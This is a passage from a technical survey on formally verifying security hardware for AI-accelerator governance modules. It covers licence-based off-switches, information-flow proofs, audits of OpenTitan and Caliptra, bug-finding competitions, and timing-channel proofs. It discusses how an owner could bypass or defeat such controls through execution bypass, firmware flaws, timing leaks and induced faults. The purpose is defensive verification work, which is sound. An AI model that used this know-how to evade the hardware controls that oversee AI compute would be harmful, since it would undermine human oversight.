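- In the variant without cryptography, the block and the authorizer share 10,000 random bits. Each nonce names 50 of them, and the license must supply their values. A hundred monthly-style licenses over five years would reveal at most half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of one license would then take about a year, provided the block enforces a one-second delay for each attempt.

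For these blocks, an engineer would again have to show that the secret cannot reach the host. The check would need an exception, because whether a block accepts a license depends on the secret, and the owner therefore learns something from every attempt. Petrie recommends giving each block a different secret, so that extracting one does not unlock the others.

### Three claims about the off-switch

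The off-switch works only if three claims are true, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The allowance changes only after a valid license, apart from counting down and resetting | Information flow, with exceptions | Two-copy proof or taint tracking |
| The gated logic stops when the allowance is zero | Ordinary safety property | Model checking of one copy |
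| Every useful computation passes through gated logic | Completeness of the whole chip | Layout audit, in Petrie's paper |

The information-flow claim is that the owner can affect the allowance only by presenting a valid license, doing work that uses it up, or switching the power off. Part of this claim, that the allowance never rises without a valid license, is an ordinary safety property, meaning one that a single bad run can disprove. But a leftover debug setting that freezes the allowance would satisfy this rule while giving the owner unlimited use. Comparing two runs that differ only in the debug setting reveals its influence. Petrie's rule that each operation lowers the allowance by one would also catch the fault, but only because someone thought to write that rule down. The information-flow claim also covers routes that nobody listed.

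Checking that the gated logic stops at zero is simpler, because a single run can show a violation and an ordinary model checker can search for one. Both kinds of check are plausible because the block is small. The Sodor processor, which Compass verified in minutes, has nearly five times as many gates. Signature checking may be the difficult part because it is largely arithmetic on very wide numbers, and both SecIC3 and guarded predicates failed on a floating-point multiplier. Petrie describes the block in text and diagrams but reports no RTL or proof.

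A single proof could cover every identical copy of a block, but a logical flaw in the block would also affect them all, which is another reason for Petrie's advice to use several designs.

The third claim is that no workload can run entirely on parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie calls this failure "execution bypass". The proposed defense is to audit the physical layout and confirm that several blocks gate every path for computation or data. Having thousands of blocks does not help if a path avoids them all. This is a long-standing requirement for what security researchers call a reference monitor, a component that decides whether to allow each access. The Purdue notes list it, under the name completeness, among the three properties a reference monitor must have.

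Completeness of gating is harder to prove than the other two claims because it concerns the whole accelerator, and because "useful computation" is not a signal that a model checker can monitor. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) reports that formal proof is most effective for localized subsystems and precisely stated properties, and is rarely enough by itself to validate a full system. Formal proof is therefore better suited to the allowance rules than to completeness of gating.

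### Memory protection in CHERI processors

The closest published proofs are about memory protection, which, like a license check, has to stop an untrusted party from giving itself more rights. CHERI, an extension to processor instruction sets, replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities. A capability combines an address with the range of memory it covers and the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. Software can narrow a capability but never widen it.

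Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues (2024), in *VeriCHERI*, set out to prove that a processor enforces this in its RTL. They start with two-copy definitions of confidentiality and integrity, and describe integrity as "interference in the opposite direction". They then simplify the integrity check to a single copy. If the memory itself works correctly, an attacker's program can alter protected data only when the processor writes to a protected address. So it is enough to prove:

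if address a is protected from the current program, the processor does not write to a

The solver checks every address a and every set of capabilities that excludes it, so one proof covers every program and every division of memory. The solver also starts from an arbitrary state instead of from reset, so a check of one clock cycle applies to any cycle of the chip's operation. The engineer may have to rule out false alarms from states the chip can never reach.

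The property assumes that address a stays protected. A separate proof by induction, called monotonicity, shows that if a program has no access to an address in one cycle, it still has none in the next, except when it hands control to the trusted operating system. Similarly, the allowance in an off-switch can only fall until a trusted check lets it rise.

Duque Antón and colleagues applied the method to CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor for embedded devices. To prove monotonicity, they had to find every place that could hold a capability, and there were 40. The solver pointed out the ones they had missed over nine failed attempts, and the tenth succeeded in 15 minutes. The integrity proof took seven minutes once they had dealt with two bugs:

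- The setup guide gave the wrong polarity for the pin that turns on all CHERI protection, so a system builder who followed the guide would have left it off.
- Storing a capability takes two memory writes, and the processor checked only the first against the permitted range.

The confidentiality check found a third bug, in which the time the processor took to reject a forbidden jump depended on two bits of protected memory. Confirming it required a two-copy check, because the forbidden data entered the processor but never appeared in a program's registers. After a fix, the two-copy check passed in 18 minutes. The whole study took about two person-months.

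Müller (2026) presented the same integrity, confidentiality and monotonicity properties as an open-source package in a March talk, *Verifying Secure Memory Compartmentalization in CHERI Processors at the RTL*. The package includes instructions for adapting the properties to other CHERI processors, with two worked examples. The talk's case study is still CHERIoT-Ibex, which is much smaller than an accelerator.

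### Third-party blocks with access to memory

Protections inside a processor do not restrict the other units on a chip. Many chips contain direct memory access (DMA) engines, which copy data without involving the processor, and manufacturers often buy these engines from other companies without seeing their RTL. An accelerator with a governance module would have the same problem, because many of its units can write to memory.

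*AKER* (Restuccia, Meza and Kastner, 2021) puts a wrapper around each untrusted block. The wrapper checks every memory request against a list of permitted addresses and stops requests for any other address before they enter the chip's internal network. After one illegal request, it cuts the block off until a trusted component, such as OpenTitan, readmits it. The wrapper adds one clock cycle to each request, which reduced performance by less than 1 percent in the tests.

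Restuccia and colleagues needed both kinds of property used for the off-switch. For example, one information-flow property requires that nothing from the untrusted block reach memory while the wrapper is resetting, and one ordinary property requires that the wrapper's settings return to their defaults after a reset. They derived the properties from a public catalog of known hardware weaknesses. For a single wrapper, they generated 164 information-flow properties and 152 ordinary ones, and checked them on a DMA engine. Connecting the wrapper to OpenTitan added 1,438 more, all but two of them about information flow. They checked all of these properties in simulation rather than by proof.

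*Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees* (Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues, 2023) criticizes that reliance on known weaknesses and offers a proof instead. Its method, UPEC-OI, compares two copies of a whole system-on-chip. The trusted parts start in the same state and receive the same outside inputs in both copies, while the untrusted blocks may behave differently. If the trusted parts ever produce different outputs, an untrusted block has interfered.

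The solver follows a difference from register to register. A difference in a hidden register of the trusted part is a warning, which becomes a violation if the difference reaches an output or a register that trusted software uses. The search continues one cycle at a time until the difference reaches no new registers. An induction step then extends the result to runs of any length. The engineers replace each untrusted block with signals that may take any value, so they do not need its RTL.

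The researchers tested UPEC-OI on OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, to which they added an access-control mechanism and two untrusted blocks. One block could issue requests, as a DMA engine does, and the other could only answer them. UPEC-OI found eight weaknesses. In one, requests from the untrusted block could delay the trusted processor's requests at a shared connection. Giving the processor priority was not enough, because earlier requests could already be waiting in the queue, so the designers added a separate connection. Another weakness, in OpenTitan's original design, meant that an unrequested reply could corrupt the chip's count of pending requests and cut a trusted unit off from everything else until reset. OpenTitan's developers acknowledged it as a security risk.

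After 19 rounds of checking and redesign, UPEC-OI proved that the two blocks could not interfere with trusted operations. The final proof took just under 18 hours of computing time for a chip with almost 14 million bits of state. Most of those bits were in units that the proof could safely leave out because no difference ever reached them. The project took about three person-months, including designing the access control.

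This is the strongest of these results for a governance module, but Mehmedagić and colleagues' threat model assumes that the outside environment is trustworthy, whereas an accelerator's owner supplies its outside inputs. Both copies in the proof always receive the same outside inputs, so the proof does not test whether those inputs alone could defeat the control. It also assumes that firmware has set up the access rules correctly.

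UPEC-OI counts even a one-cycle delay as interference. Engineers who can tolerate delays may force the timing signals to match in both copies of the design, so that the check covers only data. This weaker check would miss cases where a block stalls a trusted operation, including the shared-connection problem in Earl Grey.

### Checking chips from their manuals

All these methods need the RTL, which most manufacturers keep secret. In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2025) work from reference manuals instead. They translate the relevant pages into a formal model, add the settings the software will use, and check with a solver whether untrusted code can reach protected memory. They modeled eight commercial chips, mostly to check TrustZone, Arm's division of a chip into a secure and a non-secure world.

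The solver found a serious flaw in the ThunderX-1, a 48-core server chip, in 1.2 seconds. The chip checked each memory request against a table of protected regions, but non-secure code could rewrite the table. Marvell, the manufacturer, confirmed the flaw, found that it also affected its current OCTEON processors, and issued a fix. A license check would fail in the same way if the owner could change the settings it relies on.

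Fiedler and colleagues also completed four proofs on three chips. One showed, in a simplified single-channel model, that software can use the ThunderX-1's compression accelerator without letting it alter unrelated memory. Two showed that, under particular settings, a DMA engine and non-secure code on the Raspberry Pi Pico 2 cannot reach a protected region. The fourth showed that a lock on a Xilinx chip keeps a memory region isolated even if the secure world's DMA drivers have bugs. Each solver run took about 15 seconds or less with the faster of two tools.

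A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of the manual. The Pico 2 manual implied that non-secure code could change the DMA engine's security level, but the attempt had no effect on a real chip. One of the Pico 2 proofs therefore relies on behavior that Fiedler and colleagues observed in tests rather than on the manual. Their models also assume that each memory request finishes before the next one starts, so they cannot represent two units competing for a connection, as in Earl Grey.

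In *Verification of a Practical Hardware Security Architecture Through Static Information Flow Analysis*, Ferraiuolo, Xu and colleagues (2017) checked a simplified multi-core prototype of a TrustZone-style design. They wrote the prototype in a hardware language whose types include security levels, so the language's own analysis can check the source text for forbidden flows. Only a chip's designer can use this method.

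Nvidia's Jetson TX2, which combines Arm processor cores with a GPU, was the hardest of the eight chips to model. Fiedler and colleagues found its manual highly ambiguous, especially about how the chip's many components interact. Firmware can divide the memory into protected regions in several ways, and where the regions overlap, the manual leaves the access rights to the implementation.

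## What checks on real security hardware found and missed

FlexHEG's proponents recommend two roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Both are open source, so outside engineers can check the RTL itself instead of relying on manuals. But the published checks cover only parts of these designs, and most use simulation rather than proof.

### A scrambling key in OpenTitan

The best-documented study concerns the controller for OpenTitan's one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, in which each bit can change only once. This memory holds data for secure boot, attestation and the chip's lifecycle, the series of modes it passes through from factory to final owner. According to *OpenTitan Security Verification* (IEEE Computer Society, 2025), a summary of the study, the researchers used Radix, a commercial tool that adds taint tracking to simulation. Radix's maker, Cycuity, took part in the work. *Security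 verification of an open source hardware root of trust* is a joint account by Rizzo, for OpenTitan, and Oberg, for Cycuity. They worked with Ryan Kastner's laboratory at UC San Diego.

The team began by choosing an asset, an objective and a boundary. The asset was RndCnstKey, a key that the controller uses to scramble other secrets before storing them. Those secrets include the device's root secret and unlock tokens, so anyone with the key and the memory's contents could decrypt them. The key is a constant in the netlist, so all chips made from the same netlist share it. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* documentation tells chip makers to generate a new key before sending a design to the foundry.

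The objective was to keep the asset, RndCnstKey, confidential, and the boundary was the controller's set of outputs. The resulting rule was "RndCnstKey should not be read on the OTP outputs". Radix turns such a rule into a check that no taint from the asset reaches any signal outside the boundary.

In the simulations, the key never reached the outputs in unscrambled form, but Radix showed intermediate values of the key at the output of the scrambler, a block inside the controller. Rizzo and Oberg found this surprising but judged the risk low because the controller protects those values at its outer boundary. OpenTitan still changed the design as a precaution. An ordinary test checks only the scrambler's finished result, so it could easily have missed the problem.

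Rizzo and Oberg conclude that an adversary is unlikely to recover the key. Both had a stake in that conclusion, and the evidence for it covers only the runs the team simulated.

### How much one test explored

In *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, Meza and Kastner (2023) measured how much of the same controller a simulation reaches. They first mapped the RTL's 11,579 signals and the 32,084 possible direct flows between them. Most of these flows copy or compute data. The other 4,866 come from conditions, where one signal decides whether another gets a new value. They then ran one of OpenTitan's smoke tests, a basic check that the controller works, and recorded where taint from RndCnstKey went.

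The controller has 19 outputs. The map contains no path from the key to six of them, so no run could carry information there. In the test, taint reached 11 of the other 13. The remaining two are interrupt signals, which report an error or the end of an operation. The map contains paths from the key to these signals, but the taint remained 26 steps away. The paths may be impossible in practice, or the test may not have created the right conditions. Meza and Kastner note that determining which is true takes either a formal analysis or more simulation.

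The length of the test also affected the result. Taint reached the controller's main bus port only in the last quarter of the run, so an engineer who stopped before then would have recorded the port as untainted.

Taint on the 11 outputs shows only that they depend on the key, not that they break the rule against the key appearing there. The controller has to use the key to recover the secrets it stores. Meza and Kastner describe one of the flows, to an unlock token, as a leak. Rizzo and Oberg accept that information about the key leaves the controller in scrambled form, which makes it a permitted release. A taint bit is the same for that release as for the raw key, so a person has to examine each path.

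### Marvell's account

Chip companies rarely publish their security checks. Kumar and Maitra (2026), in *Security Verification in Practice*, describe three kinds of checks they applied at Marvell before synthesis. Because the designs are proprietary, they do not disclose actual bugs, and they used designs with no known bugs or with artificial ones. Their paper is therefore more useful as a guide to what goes wrong in security verification than as a measure of how many bugs the checks find.

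The check that took the least effort was security linting, which searches the source text for risky patterns without running the design. It flagged state machines with no defined response to unexpected states, and bit-by-bit or byte-by-byte comparisons, which can leak information through timing or power use. It also flagged control logic that accepted new settings immediately after reset, before access controls took effect. A license check with that weakness could be open to change each time the chip restarted.

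The engineers then used flow tracking in simulation to test a group of protected assets behind an access-control block. They marked the signals leaving that block as the source, and the tool reported that those signals could reach the assets. But the block releases only authorized requests, so the flow was legitimate. Kumar and Maitra explain that the rule should have used the signals entering the block as the source. On another subsystem, flow tracking found no leak, but thinking about the assets led the team to recommend additional protection.

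These checks reuse the tests that engineers write to confirm ordinary functions. Kumar and Maitra advise waiting until at least 70 percent of those tests are complete and warn that poor tests make flow tracking less effective.

The third check estimated power use from the number of signals that switch in simulation. The engineers then tried to work out the key of an AES encryption circuit from those estimates. Each trace records one simulated operation, and the key has 16 parts:

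| Traces | Key parts recovered, unmasked AES | Key parts recovered, masked AES |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 16 | not reported |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0 |

Masking clearly helped. But with 500 traces (the first row), the unprotected circuit looked as safe as the masked one, so the masked circuit could also look safer than it is at 10,000 traces. Kumar and Maitra add that they have not shown that the method works for more advanced uses of AES or for other ciphers.

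### What the public has seen of Caliptra

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip designers build into data-center processors and accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification for Caliptra’s RISC-V VeeR* names Google, AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft as the companies behind Caliptra, so it is a plausible base for a governance module. Caliptra has been publicly tested, but apparently no one has published a two-copy proof or taint-tracking study of its entire RTL.

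Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to assess Caliptra version 0.9 in August and September 2023, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). The RTL was not explicitly in scope, but NCC Group consulted it where necessary to understand the hardware, such as the mailbox through which the rest of the chip sends Caliptra commands. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project, auditors have since examined the RTL, boot code and firmware under an industry program. The project also runs automated tests of its processor core in public. Audits and tests can find flaws, but neither covers every run. The design also keeps changing, and CHIPS Alliance released the RTL for version 2.1 in October 2025.

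The closest work to a flow check concerns Adams Bridge, Caliptra's accelerator for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) traces dependencies from the RTL to the netlist to find where the random shares of a masked secret are combined. According to *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), Adams Bridge is designed to mask only the first layer of one central calculation, then merge the shares and rely on shuffling the order of operations in later layers. Other researchers had already found overlapping problems by measuring power and reading the source. The vendor considers some of these locations intentional tradeoffs, so the dispute is over how much protection the design needs rather than whether the flow exists.

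### An open accelerator

Nvidia has published the RTL of one AI accelerator, the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA). *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined the module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to the accelerator's other units, including those that access memory. A language-model workflow identified the assets, proposed a threat and wrote the tests.

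Each 50-bit request contains a 16-bit address, 32 bits of data and two flags. None of these fields identifies the sender's privilege, so the module cannot tell authorized requests from unauthorized ones. In simulation, it forwarded 30 of 31 requests to the units they addressed. It also accepted the remaining request, which had an unassigned address, but routed it to an internal placeholder that the test setup did not monitor.

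Hasan and colleagues do not claim that NVDLA is exploitable, because they tested this module alone and the surrounding chip may block untrusted requests before they reach it. They recommend filtering requests upstream, adding the sender's identity to each request, or making the module wait for an authorization check. A governance module that received its settings over such a bus would need one of these protections.

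The study used directed simulation rather than information-flow tracking, and NVDLA has no governance module. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an information-flow verification of an AI accelerator's governance module. Outsiders have little to verify yet because the proposed modules exist only as designs and the H100's internals are secret.

### Thirty-one bugs in HardFails

Researchers who check real designs cannot count the bugs they miss. In *HardFails*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by compiling a list of known bugs in PULPissimo, an open-source chip design. They and colleagues at Intel inserted 21 bugs modeled on real flaws, and ten more were already in the design.

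They then compared two commercial formal tools with 54 teams in a hacking competition. One tool searched for forbidden flows from a source to a sink, and the other checked properties that engineers wrote for each bug. The engineers knew where every bug was, while the teams had to find the bugs and relied on reading and simulating the RTL.

| Method | Found, of all 31 | Found, of the 21 inserted |
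|---|---|---|
| Flow checker | 6 | 5 |
| Property checker | 15 | 9 |
| Competition teams | 19 | 10 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because some of the other ten bugs were added to the list only after the teams reported them. The property checker also found every bug the flow checker did, partly because many of the bugs, such as a faulty password check, have no obvious source and sink. Five bugs were not found by any team.

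People and tools missed different flaws. In one case, the engineers replaced a privilege setting with a similar constant that was always true, which let unprivileged code write to protected registers. Most teams noticed the change because they looked first at the parts of the chip that control privilege, but the formal tools missed it. Only the property checker found that a debug unit compared just 31 of a password's 32 bits.

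Later competitions used a deliberately buggy version of OpenTitan. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that combined simulation, property checking, formal flow checking, linting, language models and fuzzing (automatically generating large numbers of tests) in the 2024 and 2025 events. The team used suspicious results from one method to direct another, and confirmed each bug with a test or a formal trace before reporting it.

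### Signals and requirements left off the list

A check covers only the sources, sinks and properties that someone writes down. Dessouky and colleagues report in their 2018 preprint, *When a Patch is Not Enough*, that they could write suitable properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs, even though they knew what each bug was.

Two flaws in Ariane, another open-source processor, show that a tool's model of the design can also be incomplete. In the first, when Ariane switches from the operating system to an ordinary program, it may already have fetched more instructions and data with the operating system's privileges. These remain in the cache, where the program may be able to detect them through timing. The commercial tools tracked registers but not the state of caches. In the second, Ariane took a different number of cycles to reject a forbidden address than to report an unused one. The tools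 tracked the values a circuit produced but not their timing.

Newer research tools have narrowed both gaps. Compass includes caches, though tiny ones, and SecIC3 and Fan and colleagues' CEGAR-T check timing. But an engineer still has to choose to check timing and name the signal that reveals it.

Even a sound cryptographic check can omit a requirement. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836*, some versions of Caliptra accepted a debug-unlock token meant for a different device if both devices trusted the same unlock key. A fresh random number still prevented anyone from reusing an old token. A proof that debugging requires a genuine, fresh token would therefore succeed, even though the design doesn't check that the token names the right chip. License checks also need to confirm the chip if each license is for one accelerator.

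### Assumptions that exclude real states

Some assumptions come from the choice of model. Earlier researchers had proved security properties of CHERI's instruction set, which defines what each instruction does but not how long it takes. Duque Antón and colleagues point out that these proofs do not carry over to a hardware implementation and cannot cover timing. They found the timing leak described in section 5 by checking a processor's RTL.

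Other assumptions concern the parts around the checked block. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in how Caliptra's boot code handled firmware updates. Someone who already controlled a neighboring microcontroller could alter the new firmware in memory after Caliptra verified it but before Caliptra loaded it. A check that assumed the memory stayed unchanged between those two steps would have missed the flaw.

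Attestation continued to report the digest of the firmware that Caliptra had originally verified, so the report was false even though its signature was genuine and the key remained secret. Caliptra's maintainers rated the flaw as medium severity because exploiting it required control of the other microcontroller. In a governance setting, the chip's owner might try to get that control.

### Blocks the tool cannot see into

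Formal tools often run out of memory on a full chip, so engineers replace some modules with black boxes, which have inputs and outputs but no internal logic. If the tool treats a black box's outputs as unrelated to its inputs, it misses any flow through that module. Dessouky and colleagues warn that a clean result may then mean either that the design is secure or that the engineer replaced the wrong module.

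In one address-overlap bug, an untrusted peripheral shared part of its address range with the chip's control registers and could write to them. Each range looked reasonable by itself, so the tool could detect the flaw only when it had both ranges and the connections between them. Checking for this bug involved 91 modules, and checking for a similar one involved 68 modules and more than 14,000 lines of code. The formal tools found both bugs, but the engineers knew which modules to include.

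It is safer to assume the worst about a hidden module, as UPEC-OI does with untrusted blocks and Compass does when it gives a whole module one taint bit. Both methods may raise false alarms, but simplifying a module in these ways does not hide flows that pass through it.

### Firmware outside the check

One of the five bugs that nobody found in HardFails was an AES key stored in unprotected memory. The encryption circuit read its key from an address that firmware chose, so the RTL did not show whether that address was protected. The formal tools had no fixed location to check, and the teams had looked only at the hardware.

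Governance modules would rely heavily on firmware. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used a system of language-model agents to search three open projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, for security bugs. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown bugs, including 37 in Caliptra's runtime firmware. The count includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with additional capabilities, such as physical access.

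MacDonald and colleagues also describe an earlier Caliptra bug that shows why such errors are hard to recognize. The firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privilege or the memory address it supplied, which could let the caller read or write memory it should not reach. This was a bug only because Caliptra reserves those commands for privileged callers; the code did not crash or corrupt its own memory. To recognize the bug, the agents therefore needed a description of which callers the project trusts. Checking the mailbox hardware alone would not reveal it, because the firmware decides who may issue each command.

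Mjolnir can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, it found 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware. Using the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, it found 10. The agents that read the code with the smaller model had found 18, but the agents that review findings wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied between runs, with 16 of 25 issues appearing in only one of five runs.

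Parfait, the framework from section 4, closes this gap for small devices by verifying the hardware and firmware together. Sockeye's analysis includes the settings that software will use. Neither has been shown to work on a root of trust with as many functions as Caliptra, whose runtime firmware handles more than 100 commands.

### Runs that nobody simulated

Engineers can usually check large designs only by simulation, and good tests are hard to write. Fuzzing helps by generating them automatically. *Encarsia* tested several recent fuzzers on three open-source processors with inserted bugs, using formal methods to confirm that each bug had a visible effect. The fuzzers failed to reach large sections of the designs, and their detection methods often missed bugs.

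Taint tracking lets each simulated run reveal more, and CEGAR-T reduces the computation those runs need, but neither can find a leak if the tests never put the chip into the state where it occurs. Coverage maps like Meza and Kastner's can show engineers where to look next. For OpenTitan's two untouched interrupt signals, the next step would be to write a test that triggers the relevant conditions or prove that no run can trigger them.

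## Timing, power and induced faults

A proof can reveal a leak only through effects that its model of the chip includes. An instruction-level model gives the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, so it misses every timing leak. An RTL model shows the clock cycle in which each signal changes, so it can reveal timing differences of a cycle or more. Neither model includes power use, electromagnetic emission or heat, because these depend on the physical behavior of gates and wires. Induced faults cause a more basic problem. Every proof in sections 2 to 5 assumes that the circuit matches its netlist, which is no longer true if an attacker disturbs the chip so that a gate gives the wrong output.

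Timing and power can reveal the private key that a governance module uses to sign attestations and usage reports. A license check that stores only a public key has no secret to leak, but a fault at the right moment could change its `permit` bit.

### A multiplier that takes a shortcut

Some processors finish a multiplication early when one operand is zero. Lau's MIT doctoral thesis, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (2026), gives the example of a multiplier that returns its result after one cycle if either operand is zero and after n cycles otherwise.

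Suppose a program multiplies a secret number by 5 and never outputs the product. The program leaks nothing in an instruction-level model, because the product only goes into a register, but in the RTL the multiplier's ready signal rises earlier when the secret is 0. A check that compares two copies of the design, one with the secret set to 0 and the other with it set to 7, would find this timing difference.

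Cryptographic software has relied on wrong assumptions about instruction timing. OpenSSL, a widely used library, was released with code that was secure only under a model that ignored variable-time arithmetic. HACL\*, the verified library behind Parfait's signer, assumes that integer multiplication takes constant time, but Lau notes that it does not on some ARM and i386 platforms. Parfait avoids this second problem by checking the firmware against the actual circuit.

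Leaving timing out of a threat model can also undermine attestation. Intel's SGX is a processor feature meant to protect programs even from the operating system. Its designers excluded leaks through caches and similar shared hardware from the threat model, and researchers later used speculative execution to extract its core cryptographic keys.

### Timing contracts

A timing contract lists the events in a program that may affect its timing. It allows many harmless optimizations that would be ruled out if every instruction had to take constant time. The usual contract lists the addresses of memory accesses, the outcomes of branches, and the operands of instructions whose duration varies. For the shortcut multiplier, the contract needs to list only one bit, which records whether either operand is zero.

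The contract divides the work between software and hardware. Programmers must keep secrets from influencing the listed events, and chip designers must prove that nothing else secret affects timing. For a program P with its public data, let events(P, s) be the listed events when P runs with secret s in the instruction-level model. Let timing(P, s) be what an outsider sees on the chip's wires in each cycle. The processor satisfies the contract if the following holds for every P:

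if events(P, s) = events(P, s′) for all s and s′, then timing(P, s) = timing(P, s′) for all s and s′

Checking this involves four runs, two in the instruction-level model and two on the circuit. It is difficult because the model and the circuit advance at different rates. A pipelined processor works on several instructions at once and may discard some of them, so the proof has to establish which instructions will finish.

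Model-checking methods usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that the processor computes correct results. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* took this approach with several designs, including three out-of-order processors. It found attacks on insecure designs and completed proofs for secure ones. Lau objects that anyone relying on such a proof has to inspect the processor's internals to see what the proof assumed.

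### Granite

Granite, one of the two methods in Lau's thesis, proves correct results and safe timing together. The proof is written in Rocq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step.

A contract has to leave some choices to the designer, such as exactly when the processor responds to an interrupt. A processor could leak a secret bit by responding immediately if the bit is 1 and one instruction later if it is 0. The contract allows both responses, so ordinary refinement would accept the design, for the reason given in section 2. Granite therefore requires the proof to supply a function that makes every such choice from public information alone.

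The proof obtains this function from a shadow copy of the processor that holds dummy data in place of the secrets. When a branch, memory access or multiplication reaches the execution stage, the shadow copy uses the corresponding event from the contract's list. For example, if the list records a zero operand for a multiplication, the shadow copy multiplies zeros, and otherwise nonzero numbers. The proof then shows that every signal that affects timing always has the same value in the real processor and the shadow copy. Since the shadow copy never receives the secrets, timing can depend on them only through the listed events. Parfait's emulator works in a similar way.

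The verified design is a four-stage processor that runs a subset of RISC-V and has branch prediction, exceptions and interrupts. According to *Granite*, the proof attempt exposed an error in the contract, which omitted the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives. The contract has to list this address because software can set it and it affects which instructions run next. An earlier project that verified constant-time software for RISC-V had missed this, because nothing at the instruction level makes it necessary to consider the address.

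Lau then combined the hardware proof with an automatic program analysis that had also been proved correct. In less than a second, the analysis confirmed that a compiled version of the cipher Salsa20 keeps its secrets out of the listed events. Together, the two results prove that this program leaks nothing through its timing on this processor.

With this approach, a firmware update for a governance module would need only a new software check. But the analysis doesn't yet support interrupt handlers or any but the simplest endless loops, and a module's firmware would probably contain both. The result also depends on about 700 lines that define the contract, an unverified 200-line translator to the hardware language SystemVerilog, and a model of memory. Lau did not verify caches with Granite.

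### MTIsolation

A program that keeps its secrets out of the listed events can still leak them to another program on the same chip. For example, if both programs share a cache, the first program's data may push out the second's, and the second program can detect this because its next access to that data takes longer. A governance module that shared a processor or memory with the owner's software could leak its secrets to that software in the same way.

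Lau's other method, MTIsolation, proves that programs on one chip behave as if each ran on its own machine, connected only by explicitly permitted channels. Its specification describes these separate machines. When a processor core switches programs, the specification replaces the old machine with a new one, carrying over only the items on a short list. The real chip's behavior, as seen by outside devices, must match the specification in every cycle. Because the separate machines share no cache or memory connection, the specification does not need to list known attacks.

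The chip achieves this by dividing shared resources and clearing leftover state when it switches programs. To divide the memory connection, for instance, it gives the cores alternate time slots, and each slot stays reserved even when its core has nothing to send. Lau verified a system with two four-stage RISC-V cores and a hardware monitor that controls which memory each program may use, as well as a version with caches.

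The version with caches has 2,850 lines of design, 280 lines of specification and 17,750 lines of proof, or about six lines of proof per line of design. Rocq checks its part in about 22 minutes, and a solver takes another six to check the remaining properties. Adding the caches took three to four weeks. Adding a better branch predictor took about a day and did not change the specification or the Rocq proof, because the method does not require proving that the processor computes correct results.

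Lau also describes a faster but flawed way to clear a cache. The chip labels each entry with a counter value and increases the counter at every switch, which makes all the old entries invalid at once. However, a counter of fixed size eventually wraps around, and old entries then become valid again. Testing or a bounded check might well stop before that happened, but the specification rules out the flaw because it covers runs of any length.

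Isolation does not hide how long a program runs or how long the chip takes to clear its state, which can depend on what the program did. Lau notes that padding the clearing time to a constant would stop the second leak but might slow the chip unacceptably.

Both methods cover only digital behavior within a single clock domain, and an accelerator probably has several. They also don't prove that the chip ever responds, since, as Lau points out, an unresponsive chip leaks no secrets either. A usage reporter would need a separate proof that it actually sends reports. The designs use research languages. Lau expects many of the techniques to work for Verilog, the industry's usual language, but the thesis doesn't demonstrate this.

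### FastPath

*FastPath* (Deutschmann, Meza and colleagues, 2025) applies a combination of three methods from earlier sections to ordinary RTL. It aims to show that the data a circuit processes cannot affect its control outputs, such as the signal that a result is ready.

1. A map of the design's signals shows whether any path leads from the data to the control outputs. If there is none, the proof is complete.
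2. Otherwise, a simulation with taint tracking records which registers the data reaches.
3. A solver then compares two copies of the design. It assumes that all the registers the taint did not reach have equal values in both copies, and checks that these registers and the control outputs still match one cycle later.

As in VeriCHERI, the solver starts from an arbitrary state, so a successful check holds for runs of any length. If the simulation missed a path, the solver finds it and an engineer decides whether it is harmless.

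The older version of the method used only the solver, and engineers had to inspect every newly affected signal by hand. The table compares the number of these inspections. "Restricted" means that timing does not depend on the data only if software or the surrounding system meets stated conditions, such as avoiding certain instructions.

| Design | Bits of state | Timing independent of data? | Inspections, solver only | Inspections, FastPath |
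|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 circuit | 2,162 | Yes | 33 | 0 |
| AES circuit (OpenCores) | 554 | Yes | 19 | 0 |
| AES circuit (secworks) | 2,470 | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| CVA6 divider | 217 | Restricted | 12 | 3 |
| Featherweight RISC-V arithmetic unit | 331 | Restricted | 9 | 4 |
| ZipCPU divider | 142 | No | 9 | 1 |
| cv32e40s processor | 5,624 | Restricted | 30 | 19 |
| BOOM processor | 41,948 | Restricted | 185 | 24 |

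Computing time was negligible. A simulation took one or two minutes, and each solver check took less than ten seconds after at most about five minutes of setup. Engineers' time matters much more, since Deutschmann and colleagues say that manually inspecting designs like these can take weeks to months. They did not measure engineers' hours, so the table shows only roughly how much work FastPath saves.

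FastPath's result for BOOM has no cycle limit, whereas Compass (section 3) covered only 28 cycles of a version of BOOM. But FastPath proved a narrower property, showing only which instructions have safe timing.

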